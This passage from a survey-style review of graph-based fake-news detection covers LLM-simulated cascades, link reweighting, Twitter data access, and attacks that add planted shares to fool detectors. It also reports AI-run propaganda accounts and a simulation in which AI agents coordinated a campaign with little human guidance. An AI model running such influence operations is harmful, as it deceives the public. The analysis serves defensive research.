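AVOID beats plain BERT by 16 points on PolitiFact, but it beats the best competitor by 3.4 points there and by 1.8 points on both GossipCop and Weibo. The PolitiFact test set has about 148 articles, so a 3.4-point lead is about five articles. The leads on GossipCop and Weibo are based on many more articles. Some of AVOID's advantage over text-only detectors may come from images, since accuracy fell slightly when the researchers removed them.

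Simulating every article instead of only the difficult ones raised accuracy by another 0.6–1.2% but used more than three times as much language-model input and output.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave graph-based detectors the earliest part of each story's real spread. With the first 10% of interactions, the best of these detectors was 86.3% accurate on PolitiFact and 86.9% on GossipCop. With 30%, the best scores were 88.6% and 88.1%. AVOID reached 90.8% and 89.3% with no interactions. Content-based detectors, which didn't use the spread either, reached 88.0% and 87.8%, so they were also more accurate than the graph-based detectors given the first 10%. The time and evidence that 10% represents vary by story, though. For a popular story it could be hundreds of retweets, and while a story is still spreading, nobody knows what share of its interactions has already happened.

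### Can simulated reactions add information?

Let $Y$ be the correct verdict, $T$ the article and $G$ the simulated graph. If the language model and the personas are fixed, and the agents consult nothing else, then $G$ depends only on the article and on random choices. It follows that

$$I(Y; G \mid T) = 0 ,$$

where the left side is the information that the graph gives about the verdict once the article is known. For an ideal reader who could extract everything the article reveals, the simulation would be useless. Real reactions are different. Dan might know that the barbecue site publishes comedy, or live next to the park and see people grilling there.

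BERT is far from an ideal reader. DeepSeek-V3 contains much more knowledge about the world, and a simulation can pass some of that knowledge to a smaller classifier, so AVOID can help even without adding information. The verifiers' fact-checking tools can also add information by bringing in evidence from outside the article. Accuracy clearly declined when the researchers removed the verifiers. The paper doesn't specify the tools, or whether they could find PolitiFact's verdicts, which are the labels AVOID is meant to predict.

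AVOID's training even pushes the simulated graph towards the text. Gu and colleagues treat each of the two vectors as a shared signal $s$ plus noise:

$$x_c = s + \epsilon_c , \qquad x_g = s + \epsilon_g .$$

The model then penalises differences between the article and its spread, and removing this penalty substantially lowered accuracy. The penalty treats anything found only in the spread as noise. That makes sense for cleaning up a simulation, but a real cascade is useful mainly for the information that the article lacks.

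One of the paper's examples is a false story about an Obama-led coup and a plot to kill off Trump supporters. Its real cascade was large, but only a handful of agents took part in the simulated one. The researchers explain that the agents treated the story as too implausible to pass on, and that the language model's safety training also discourages spreading such material. The small cascade could well help AVOID classify the story, but it reflects the model's assessment of the text and poorly predicts what people did.

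On average, the simulated cascades resemble real ones. Their average depth on PolitiFact is 4.5, compared with 4.2 in the real data, and the mix of positive, neutral and negative comments is also similar. These averages pool true and false stories, so they don't show whether the simulation reproduces any difference between the two. Even a perfect copy of a cascade's shape would probably help little, because shape alone predicts truth only weakly. Invented accounts also have no sharing record to learn from.

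The way language models imitate sharing also makes this problem worse. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) gave several models the profiles of 1,571 survey participants in the United States and South Korea and asked the models to answer as those people. The participants had rated how far they believed various false claims and whether they would share them. The rank correlation between believing and sharing was 0.34 to 0.61 among the real people, depending on the survey, and 0.74 to 0.96 among the simulated ones. Information about people's personal networks helped predict the real answers but made little or no difference to the simulated ones.

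An audience like that shares what it finds believable and pays little attention to friends, so its cascades mostly measure plausibility. AVOID's personas come from real comments, which may reduce the problem, and its agents do see their friends' actions. *LLMs are Introvert* (2025) also simulated how information spreads and found a considerable gap between the agents' behaviour and people's, particularly in stances and psychological states. Prompting the model to work through stages of social reasoning made its agents more human-like.

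Generated comments raise the same question without a simulated network. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaboration and Controversy Among Experts*, trained a language model to write comments in the style of real users. With only two real comments per post, their detector was 76.4% accurate on Twitter 15 and 75.1% on Twitter 16. Adding 14 generated comments to each post raised accuracy to 80.4% and 79.6%. In most settings, generated comments worked better than additional real ones, which suggests that their value does not lie in predicting what people would say.

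Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the comments' variety and to the extra knowledge trained into the generator. The knowledge seems to account for less of it. On the two Twitter datasets, removing all generated comments lowered the average of three scores by 3.2 points, while removing only the knowledge training lowered it by 0.8. Some of this knowledge is also false. Wang and colleagues praise one generated comment for stating that the basketball player LeBron James "is a rookie in the league", but James joined the league in 2003 and was a veteran by the time of the tweet.

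The AVOID paper doesn't test whether the simulated graph improves on DeepSeek-V3's own judgment of the article, made with the same fact-checking tools. If replacing the graph with that judgment left accuracy unchanged, the simulated audience would add computation without improving detection. The closest comparison is with ARG, which uses a language model's reasoning without a simulation but has no fact-checking tools.

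### Reweighting the links that exist

Other methods keep the real interactions and try to make better use of them. *DECOR* (Wu and Hooi, 2023) starts from the graph of articles with common sharers that Kim and colleagues later used. Some of the graph's links are misleading, since two widely shared stories will have many sharers in common even if one is false and the other true.

DECOR corrects for popularity. Its underlying model assumes that the number of common sharers $C$ follows a Poisson distribution. The mean is $bp$ if the two articles have the same verdict and $bq$ if they don't, where $b$ grows with the popularity of both and $p$ is larger than $q$. The evidence for a shared verdict is then the ratio

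$$\frac{P(C \mid \text{same verdict})}{P(C \mid \text{different verdicts})} = e^{-b(p-q)}\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{C} .$$

Suppose $p = 2$, $q = 1$ and two articles have three common sharers. If both are obscure, with $b = 1$, the ratio is 2.9, so the overlap suggests that they have the same verdict. If both are popular, with $b = 5$, the expected number of common sharers is 10 for the same verdict and 5 for different verdicts. The ratio is then 0.05, so an overlap of three suggests different verdicts. In practice, DECOR gives the overlap and the two articles' popularity to a small neural network, which is trained together with the detector and computes a new weight for each link.

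With an ordinary graph convolutional network, this raised F1 from 89.6 to 94.8 on PolitiFact and from 86.7 to 89.7 on GossipCop. Wu and Hooi tested on the newest 20% of articles but built one graph from the whole dataset, so the training graph included later shares. When Kim and colleagues built separate graphs for each period, DECOR's advantage over the same kind of network fell to 1.7 points on PolitiFact and 1.0 on GossipCop. The two papers use different selections of articles, so the drop may not be entirely due to the stricter test. Kim and colleagues plausibly suggest that an article's popularity in the graph keeps changing as new shares arrive, so patterns that DECOR learned on the old graph don't fit the new one.

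Their detector, DAWN, avoids this problem because the time of a share doesn't change. The early shares they found most reliable are also the only ones available soon after publication.

DECOR and DAWN help more with misleading links than with missing ones. Neither helps an article that has no links, because DECOR sets the weight to zero wherever two articles have no sharers in common, and DAWN also only adjusts existing links. Both methods start from accounts with at least three shares, so an article that spreads only among newcomers stays isolated.

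Karnam and colleagues try to fill in missing information about new accounts. In their data, 27% of the Reddit accounts and 19% of the GossipCop accounts did not appear in the training set. Their detector describes a known account by its position in a network of who has replied to whom, and approximates a new account's description from those of known accounts. They report that this raises macro F1 by around 9–10% for accounts absent from the training data. But the approximation can't include anything the new user has shared, and it will be wrong about anyone who resembles the known users only on the surface.

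### Links that don't exist when a story breaks

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) object in *Bridging Thoughts and Words* that many graph methods use links between articles that aren't available in real-time detection. A researcher with a finished dataset can connect a test article to everything its audience ever shared, which isn't possible when a detector has to judge the article on the morning it appears.

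The barbecue post shows how far this objection applies. When Ana posts it, it has no links to other articles. Ben's retweet at 9:10 connects it to the false article he shared weeks ago. Cleo's retweet at 9:20 adds an equally strong link to a true article, which balances the evidence. Dan also shared the false article, so after his retweet at 9:30 the post has two sharers in common with the false article and one with the true article. Links to older articles can therefore appear within minutes if people who have shared articles before retweet the post, but the first few links may be little use as evidence. Links that depend on stories published next week, or on someone sharing the post next month, are never available in time.

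Kim and colleagues' time-ordered setup addresses only part of the objection, because their test graph includes every share up to the end of the test period. An article from the start of that period may have collected shares for weeks or months before DAWN classifies it. Monti and colleagues tested cascades hour by hour. A similar test for links between articles would rebuild the graph for each test article using only, say, its first hour of shares. Neither DECOR nor DAWN was evaluated this way.

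Wang, Sheng and colleagues avoid the problem by building a separate graph from the text of each article. The graph links neighbouring sentences to each other and each sentence to the people, places and organisations it mentions. It is complete as soon as the article appears, but it contains no account interactions.

### Access to Twitter data

Missing data became a much bigger obstacle in 2023. In February, Twitter announced that it would end free access to its API, the interface through which programs download tweets. Later that year, it closed its free academic programme, which had let approved researchers collect up to 10 million tweets a month.

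This affects old datasets too. Some contain only tweet IDs, so anyone who wants the text has to download the tweets again. Karnam and colleagues say this is prohibitively expensive for their GossipCop stories, which end in December 2018. They used ready-made BERT vectors instead, so they could test detectors on those vectors but couldn't encode the tweets with a newer language model.

Even a team that can pay will get only the tweets that are still online. Wu and Hooi's version of GossipCop had 16,599 articles and 963,009 shares, while the version that Kim and colleagues used a year later had 8,763 articles and 516,172 shares. Neither paper explains the difference, and deletions may account for only part of it, since the teams could have selected articles differently. Deletions are also unlikely to be random. If Twitter has suspended many of the accounts that spread false stories, those stories'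 audiences will look smaller and more ordinary in the remaining data than they were.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers two legal routes to newer data. Article 40(12) requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to data that are already public, if the research concerns systemic risks in the EU. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers apply through a national regulator for data that aren't public. Researchers have been able to apply under Article 40(4) since 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect. In principle, their applications could cover records that no public Twitter dataset contains, such as how each retweeter came across a post.

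In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act, partly because it had failed to give researchers access to public data. The Commission objected that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting this data independently, for example by scraping, and that its application process created unnecessary barriers. Better access to current posts would let researchers build new datasets, but it wouldn't restore the deleted tweets in old ones.

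## When accounts and interactions are manipulated

Some accounts in a graph may exist only to make a story look popular. Their operators decide what they share, so the graph partly reflects a plan rather than people's habits. This can help a detector, since accounts that follow the same plan tend to behave alike, but it can also mislead the detector if the operators control accounts that have mostly shared true stories.

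In *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023) simulated accounts that added shares to a graph. A graph convolutional network (GCN) then misclassified 92% of the targeted fake posts from PolitiFact and 64% of those from GossipCop. A graph attention network misclassified 33% and 21%, respectively. Posts with more than 100 shares were far harder to affect. Researchers have proposed several defences but have hardly tested them against deliberate manipulation.

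### Bots, coordinated networks and AI-run accounts

A bot is an account run wholly or partly by software. A 2018 study by Shao and colleagues, summarised in *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), found that bots shared a disproportionate amount of material from low-credibility sources during the 2016 US election. Researchers disagree about how much bots matter in general. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) cites other studies that found bots played only a marginal role.

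Most of the recent figures come from X itself. The company told British MPs that it had suspended 800 million accounts in 2024 for manipulation and spam (Cluley, *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year*, 2026). In July 2026 it removed 42,000 chatbot accounts (The News International, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, 2026). In October it suspended 13,000 accounts that it linked to influence operations involving Iran, China and Russia, but it didn't disclose how many were linked to each country (Sunil, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*, 2026).

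These figures count what X caught. They don't show how many such accounts remain or how much false news they share, which is what matters for a detector. They also reveal little about the accounts' influence. In August 2026 X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta, who used to analyse such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, asks what the rest were doing and reports that a researcher who reconstructed some of the network's activity found essentially no audience. Six such networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 US midterms had produced 705,864 tweets, 84% of which got no likes.

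A tweet that nobody reads can still affect a detector, because in a sharing graph, an account without followers adds a link to an article just as a popular account does. A manipulation campaign could therefore, without persuading anyone, change how the detector classifies the article it promotes.

The accounts a detector covers depend on the kind of graph it uses. *Digital Yard Signs*, a report from Clemson University, describes a network of AI-run political accounts that only replied to other people's posts. None of these accounts would appear in a retweet tree, but many could appear in a graph of comments.

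Language models can write posts for human operators or run the accounts themselves. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT for posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds and published them on several platforms. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn of accounts run by swarms, which they define as groups of AI agents that maintain lasting identities, adapt to the reactions they get and pursue a shared goal with some autonomy. The components already exist, but as of October 2026 nobody had proved that fully autonomous swarms were in wide use, according to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026).

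USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI agents coordinated a campaign with limited human guidance. The agents used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, so the models of late 2026 could presumably run such campaigns better.

### When coordination leaves a trace

Cinelli and colleagues looked for coordination in 11.3 million tweets by 1.2 million accounts from the month before the UK election of December 2019. They described each account by the tweets it had retweeted and measured how similar every pair of accounts was. Popular tweets counted for less, because two strangers can easily retweet the same speech by a party leader. A common formula gives each tweet a weight of

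$$w_t = \log\frac{N}{n_t},$$

where $N$ is the number of accounts and $n_t$ is how many of them retweeted tweet $t$. Both accounts' weights enter the similarity, so a match counts in proportion to $w_t^2$. With 1.2 million accounts, a match on a tweet with 10 retweeters counts about 22 times as much as a match on one with 100,000.

The researchers kept the strongest 1% of the links between accounts and classed the accounts those links connected as coordinated. These accounts retweeted sooner than others, were closer to the start of the cascade and drew in slightly more people. The first two differences are partly the same finding, because the cascades are inferred trees. Someone who retweets early has fewer people they could have retweeted from, so the method will tend to place them near the root.

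A detector could use these traces, but they indicate coordination rather than falsehood. A cutoff at the strongest 1% will always flag something, even in a dataset where nobody coordinates. Party volunteers and pop fans also retweet the same things at the same time. Cinelli and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods are much better at finding coordination than at telling harmful cases from harmless ones. Earlier studies found little or no correlation between coordination and automation, so a bot detector is a poor substitute for a coordination detector.

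Still, some graph-based detectors may already benefit from traces of coordination. DAWN relies partly on accounts that habitually share news early, and a coordinated network would share early and consistently. If many of the early sharers belong to such networks, DAWN partly detects coordination, and its accuracy depends on the networks' operators continuing to work as they did when the data were collected.

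Interaction traces could become more important as text gets less informative. According to The Washington Times (2026), accounts in the USC simulation could reveal coordination by quickly amplifying the same material and echoing one another, even when each post looked genuine. A text detector that analyzes one post at a time can't pick up that pattern.

### Are interactions harder to fake than text?

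Monti and colleagues suggested in 2019 that spreading patterns would be harder to manipulate than text, and Rosenfeld and colleagues argued in 2020 that changing a cascade's shape requires influencing many honest users. The basic idea is sound, because a writer controls every word of an article but only some of the people who share it, and can't remove the others. A language model can rewrite an article in one request, whereas building convincing accounts takes time or money.

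A manipulator can also make a post look more trustworthy without influencing honest users. Ben and Dan have both shared a false article before, which makes the barbecue post look suspicious. If the manipulator uses several accounts with spotless records to share the post too, its audience looks more trustworthy on average, even though Ben and Dan have done nothing differently.

Wang and colleagues tested this weakness on two sharing graphs built from FakeNewsNet. Software learned by trial and error which shares to add for a group of simulated accounts. It added a few hundred shares to the PolitiFact graph, which has over a million, and at most about 3,000 to the GossipCop graph, which has over three million. For comparison, the researchers also added shares at random. The table gives the percentage of targeted fake posts that each detector misclassified afterwards.

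| Detector | PolitiFact, random shares | PolitiFact, learned shares | GossipCop, random shares | GossipCop, learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 45 | 92 | 28 | 64 |
| Graph attention network | 14 | 33 | 6 | 21 |
| GraphSAGE | 13 | 28 | 25 | 36 |

These percentages include posts that the detectors would have got wrong anyway. The paper doesn't report error rates for the targeted fake posts before the shares were added. Across fake and real posts together, the GCN had been wrong about 13% of the time on PolitiFact and 17% on GossipCop, and the attention network 14% and 16%. The learned shares therefore made the GCN much less accurate, but they changed fewer of its verdicts than the 92% figure suggests. Random shares alone raised the GCN's error rate to 45% on PolitiFact and 28% on GossipCop. The PolitiFact results also rest on at most 62 posts, compared with 1,547 on GossipCop.

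True posts were vulnerable too. On GossipCop, the GCN misclassified 89% of the targeted true posts after the learned additions and 22% after random ones. On PolitiFact, the learned additions did no better than random ones, with 31% and 33% of the posts misclassified. So a manipulator could try to get an accurate story flagged as fake, which might do more harm than getting a false one past the detector.

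### Why popular posts are safer

In another experiment, with fewer simulated accounts, Wang and colleagues grouped the targeted fake posts by how many people had shared them. These are again the percentages misclassified afterwards:

| Shares before the test | GCN, PolitiFact | Attention network, PolitiFact | GCN, GossipCop | Attention network, GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 30 | 16 | 22 | 14 |
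| 10 to 99 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 11 |
| 100 or more | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Simple averaging explains much of this. Take a detector that averages its sharers' records, where 1 means only fake stories and 0 means only true ones. If a post has $n$ ordinary sharers with an average of $\bar r$, and $k$ accounts with a record of 0 join them, the new average is

$$\frac{n}{n+k}\,\bar r .$$

Five such accounts halve the average for a post with five sharers, but lower it by less than 5% for a post with 100.

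Part of the gap between rare and popular posts might exist without any manipulation, because GNNs tend to make more mistakes on points with few neighbours. The experiment has no error rates from before the shares were added, so it can't separate the two causes. Either way, the graph is least reliable for posts it has the least information about, and such posts are common because most cascades on Twitter are tiny.

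This makes early detection riskier. If a detector acts on the first few shares, a handful of controlled accounts can outweigh the genuine ones. These shares may also be unusually likely to come from controlled accounts, because coordinated accounts retweeted quickly in the UK data. A detector that also uses the text could reduce this risk without waiting for more shares, by relying mostly on the text at first and giving the graph more weight as the audience grows.

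Manipulation was also more effective on posts that the detector had classified with low confidence. On PolitiFact, after manipulation, the attention network misclassified 33% of the fake posts it had originally scored between 0.5 and 0.7, and 18% of the other fake posts.

### What the test assumed

The simulated manipulators could see the whole graph, including which posts were fake, and knew what type of GNN the detector used, though not its learned weights. They also received a detector's classifications as feedback while they learned. Wang and colleagues justify the access to the graph by arguing that social-media data are public, but this has been less true since Twitter ended free bulk access in 2023.

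The test kept the text features fixed, so an account's description didn't change when it shared something new. The test also didn't include a strong language model that read the article. In a detector such as SAFER, which adds a text score to a vote among the sharers, false shares would not change the text score. The 92% therefore doesn't apply to combined detectors.

Other assumptions made manipulation harder. The accounts could add shares but not delete any, and they couldn't interfere with the training data. But the platform never suspended an account during the test, which made manipulation easier and which a real operator probably couldn't rely on.

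The test also doesn't directly contradict the arguments from 2019 and 2020, which were about retweet trees. Wang and colleagues used a sharing graph partly because they considered trees impractical to manipulate. They reasoned that an operator would need many accounts to change a tree, and that simple outlier checks would detect the change. In *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024) extended the result to two kinds of propagation tree and to links between articles, although their simulation could double a post's shares.

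Their GCN misclassified 20% of the fake PolitiFact posts before any manipulation and 16% after random additions. So the GCN's weakness to random shares in the 2023 test may have come from how Wang and colleagues set up their detector or chose their accounts.

The claim that interactions are harder to fake than text is convincing for popular posts but much weaker for the rest, because doubling a post's audience is easy when it has five shares but expensive and conspicuous when it has 5,000. Nobody can yet estimate from these experiments how much harder interactions are to fake, because the tests of rewritten text used different detectors and measured different things.

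Operators may also be getting better at imitating ordinary accounts. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* covers unattributed accounts that spread pro-Russian or pro-Chinese content. VPN Central's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online* reports that each side had about 5,000 to 11,000 active accounts from 2024 to 2026, but that the accounts posted less often and some operators reused older profiles instead of creating new ones. An older profile may have a sharing history that a detector has learned to associate with reliable accounts.

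### Robust aggregation

Wang and colleagues attribute the GCN's weakness to the weighted average it takes over a point's neighbours. An average has a low breakdown point, the fraction of inputs someone must corrupt to move the result as far as they like. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a less sensitive statistic, such as the median.

Robust aggregation, such as taking the median instead of the average, is weakest on sparse graphs, where it is needed most. The median stops helping once false accounts are in the majority, and on a sparse graph that takes only a few. For example, five people with records of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 have an average of 0.82. If three false accounts with records of 0 join them, the average falls to 0.51 but the median only to 0.75. If the same three accounts join just two people, with records of 0.9 and 0.8, the median falls to 0, below the average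 of 0.34.

Using the median can also discard useful information. Suppose 40% of the people who share a typical false story have a record of 1, compared with 10% for a true story, and everyone else has a record of 0. The averages are 0.4 and 0.1, but both medians are 0.

Wang and colleagues recommend robust GNNs, anomaly detection and training on manipulated examples, but they didn't test any of these. Their closest evidence is a comparison of the GCN with the attention network, which can learn to give some neighbours less weight. Without manipulation, the attention network was about as accurate as the GCN, scoring 86.0% against 86.7% on PolitiFact and 84.2% against 82.8% on GossipCop. After manipulation, it misclassified about a third as many fake posts as the GCN. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, its advantage was smaller on PolitiFact, where it misclassified 70% of the fake posts and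 the GCN misclassified all of them. On GossipCop, the attention network misclassified 23% and the GCN 57%.

### Finding coordinated accounts first

Another defence is to identify coordinated accounts and remove them, or trust them less, before classifying news. In *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024) looked for such accounts on Facebook, Telegram and X, where they examined 6 million posts by 178,379 accounts from May and June 2024. They compared the web links that accounts had shared, much as Cinelli and colleagues compared retweets. They then raised the thresholds for how similar two accounts had to be and how well connected an account had to be to other similar accounts, moving both together until only tightly knit groups remained.

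Researchers found networks that promoted Russian-affiliated media on X and Telegram, and others that spread highly partisan and low-credibility material. The method's strict thresholds should protect many legitimate users from being wrongly flagged, but there is no list of truly coordinated accounts to check how many the method missed or wrongly included. It also ignores accounts that shared fewer than ten different links, which is a growing drawback if operators are making their accounts post less.

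To detect AI-run accounts, *TRACE-Bot* (2026) also runs two detectors of AI-generated text over all of an account's tweets and summarises the scores, for example by their average and the share above a threshold. Combining many tweets should be more reliable than judging one, provided that the model's writing still differs from a person's. However, AI-written text doesn't prove bad intent, and detectors of this kind also flag some human writing. The one that Cinus and colleagues used had a precision of 0.87 to 0.97 on their validation data, so 3 to 13 of every 100 texts it flagged weren't AI-generated.

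Neither Cinelli's nor Cinus's team measured how removing coordinated accounts would affect a fake-news detector. SAFER's results give a rough idea of the possible loss, since its F1 on GossipCop fell by 13 points when its researchers excluded more of the most frequent sharers. They chose those accounts for their volume, not for coordination, and the test data contained no deliberate attack, so removing coordinated accounts might lower F1 less and might improve detection during an attack. But accounts with extremely regular habits are often the most informative in the data.

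Platforms also have a commercial reason to limit detection. Luca Luceri, who worked on both the USC simulation and the 2024 study, told The Washington Times that aggressive detection could reduce the number of active users, on which advertising income depends.

### Separating noise in text from noise in structure

*Propagation Structure-Semantic Transfer Learning for Robust Fake News Detection* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) addresses how errors in the text and errors in the links make each other worse when a GNN processes both together. A garbled comment produces a misleading vector, and an unreliable link passes that vector on to other nodes.

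Their method, PSS-TL, first trains two "teacher" networks separately. One receives only the text of the news. The other receives only a graph that links articles with common sharers, and no text at all. A third network, the "student", uses both kinds of data and learns from the correct labels and from the two teachers. In simplified form, its training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda D_{\text{structure}} + (1-\lambda) D_{\text{text}},$$

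where each $D$ measures how far the student's output is from that of one teacher, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Further terms bring the student's internal vectors closer to the teachers'.

The table compares its accuracy with that of three other detectors designed for unreliable interactions. EBGCN estimates how uncertain each link is, UPSR rebuilds the propagation tree, and DECOR reweights links between articles. Where a detector has several versions, the table shows the one that uses a GCN.

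| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| EBGCN | 89.9 | 96.7 |
| DECOR | 88.7 | 97.2 |
| UPSR | 91.5 | 96.9 |
| PSS-TL | 93.2 | 97.7 |
| PSS-TL without the text teacher | 90.3 | 97.4 |
| PSS-TL without the structure teacher | 91.9 | 97.3 |

The gains are small. The PolitiFact test set has about 63 articles, and the method classifies roughly one more of them correctly than UPSR does. Removing either teacher lowers the number of correct classifications by one or two. On GossipCop, the method leads DECOR by about five articles out of nearly 1,100. It also requires training three networks instead of one, and the paper doesn't report how much extra computation this takes.

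Chen and colleagues also trained PSS-TL on GossipCop and tested it on claims about COVID-19, where it was 89.5% accurate and DECOR was 84.2% accurate. About 90% of those claims are true, so a detector that labeled every claim true would have been about 90% accurate.

In robustness tests that randomly hid some of the text features, some of the links, or both, PSS-TL outperformed the other detectors, even at a noise ratio of 50%, and its accuracy was more stable. This is useful evidence of how it handles deleted posts and incomplete data, but much weaker evidence of how it handles manipulation. The tests hid information at random, while an operator adds misleading shares in chosen places. In the 2023 test, the GCN made roughly twice as many errors when the added shares were chosen as when they were random. PSS-TL's structure teacher and its student both rely on which articles have sharers in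 common, so false shares would affect the input to both.
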